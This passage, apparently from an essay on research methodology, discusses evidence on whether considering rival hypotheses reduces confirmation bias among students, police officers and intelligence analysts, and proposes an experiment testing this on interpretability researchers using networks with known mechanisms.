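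These differences could make considering alternatives more or less effective for researchers than for students. A researcher with more invested in her explanation may have more bias to reduce, but may also put less effort into arguing against herself. The students who wrote about firefighters had no such investment, since the experimenters had chosen their explanations for them. A researcher's knowledge should help her think of plausible rivals, and Hirt and Markman found that plausibility matters, but it also gives her more ways to explain away a bad result.

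Dando and Ormerod (2017) examined decision logs from real investigations and found that senior police officers considered more hypotheses early on than inexperienced officers did. But when Kerstholt and Eikelboom (2007) asked crime analysts to take a fresh look at a case, knowing the investigating team's theory influenced their conclusions, and it influenced analysts with about seven years' experience no less than those with about seven months'. Even experts who are good at producing alternatives may therefore need to work without knowing which hypothesis is favoured.

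The trials of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses come closest to expert research, because the participants were professionals using a method designed for their job. These trials also produced some of the least encouraging results. But intelligence analysts usually judge evidence that others collected, while an interpretability researcher can run a new experiment. The table of hypotheses might help her choose that experiment even if it doesn't help her judge the results she already has.

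None of these studies tested whether considering rival hypotheses makes interpretability researchers less biased. An experimenter could test this with Khan and colleagues' 84 networks, because their true mechanisms are known. She could give every researcher the same plausible but wrong explanation of a component and randomly assign them to three equal groups. The first group would test the explanation as they normally would, the second would list two rivals first, and the third would write the best case against it. If O'Brien's result applies to this kind of work, the third group should reject the wrong explanation most often, and the second should do little better than the first.
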